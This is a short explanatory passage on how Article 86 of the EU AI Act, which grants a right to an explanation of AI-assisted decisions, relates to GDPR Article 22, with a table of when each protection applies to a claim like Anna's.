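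Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions in which an official took part, if the decision relies on a high-risk system's output and the person considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (SpringLex, 2024) places the duty to explain on the body using the system, here Anna's office. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so the right seems to have applied since August 2026. But it did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, and an agency could argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply.

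| Protection | When it applies to a claim like Anna's |
|---|---|
| Limit on solely automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Since May 2018 |
| Information about the logic of an automated decision (GDPR) | Since May 2018 |
| Explanation when an official also took part (AI Act, Article 86) | Apparently since 2 August 2026, but open to dispute |
| Human oversight of new systems (AI Act, Article 14) | From 2 December 2027 |
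| Human oversight of systems public authorities already use | By 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant change in design |
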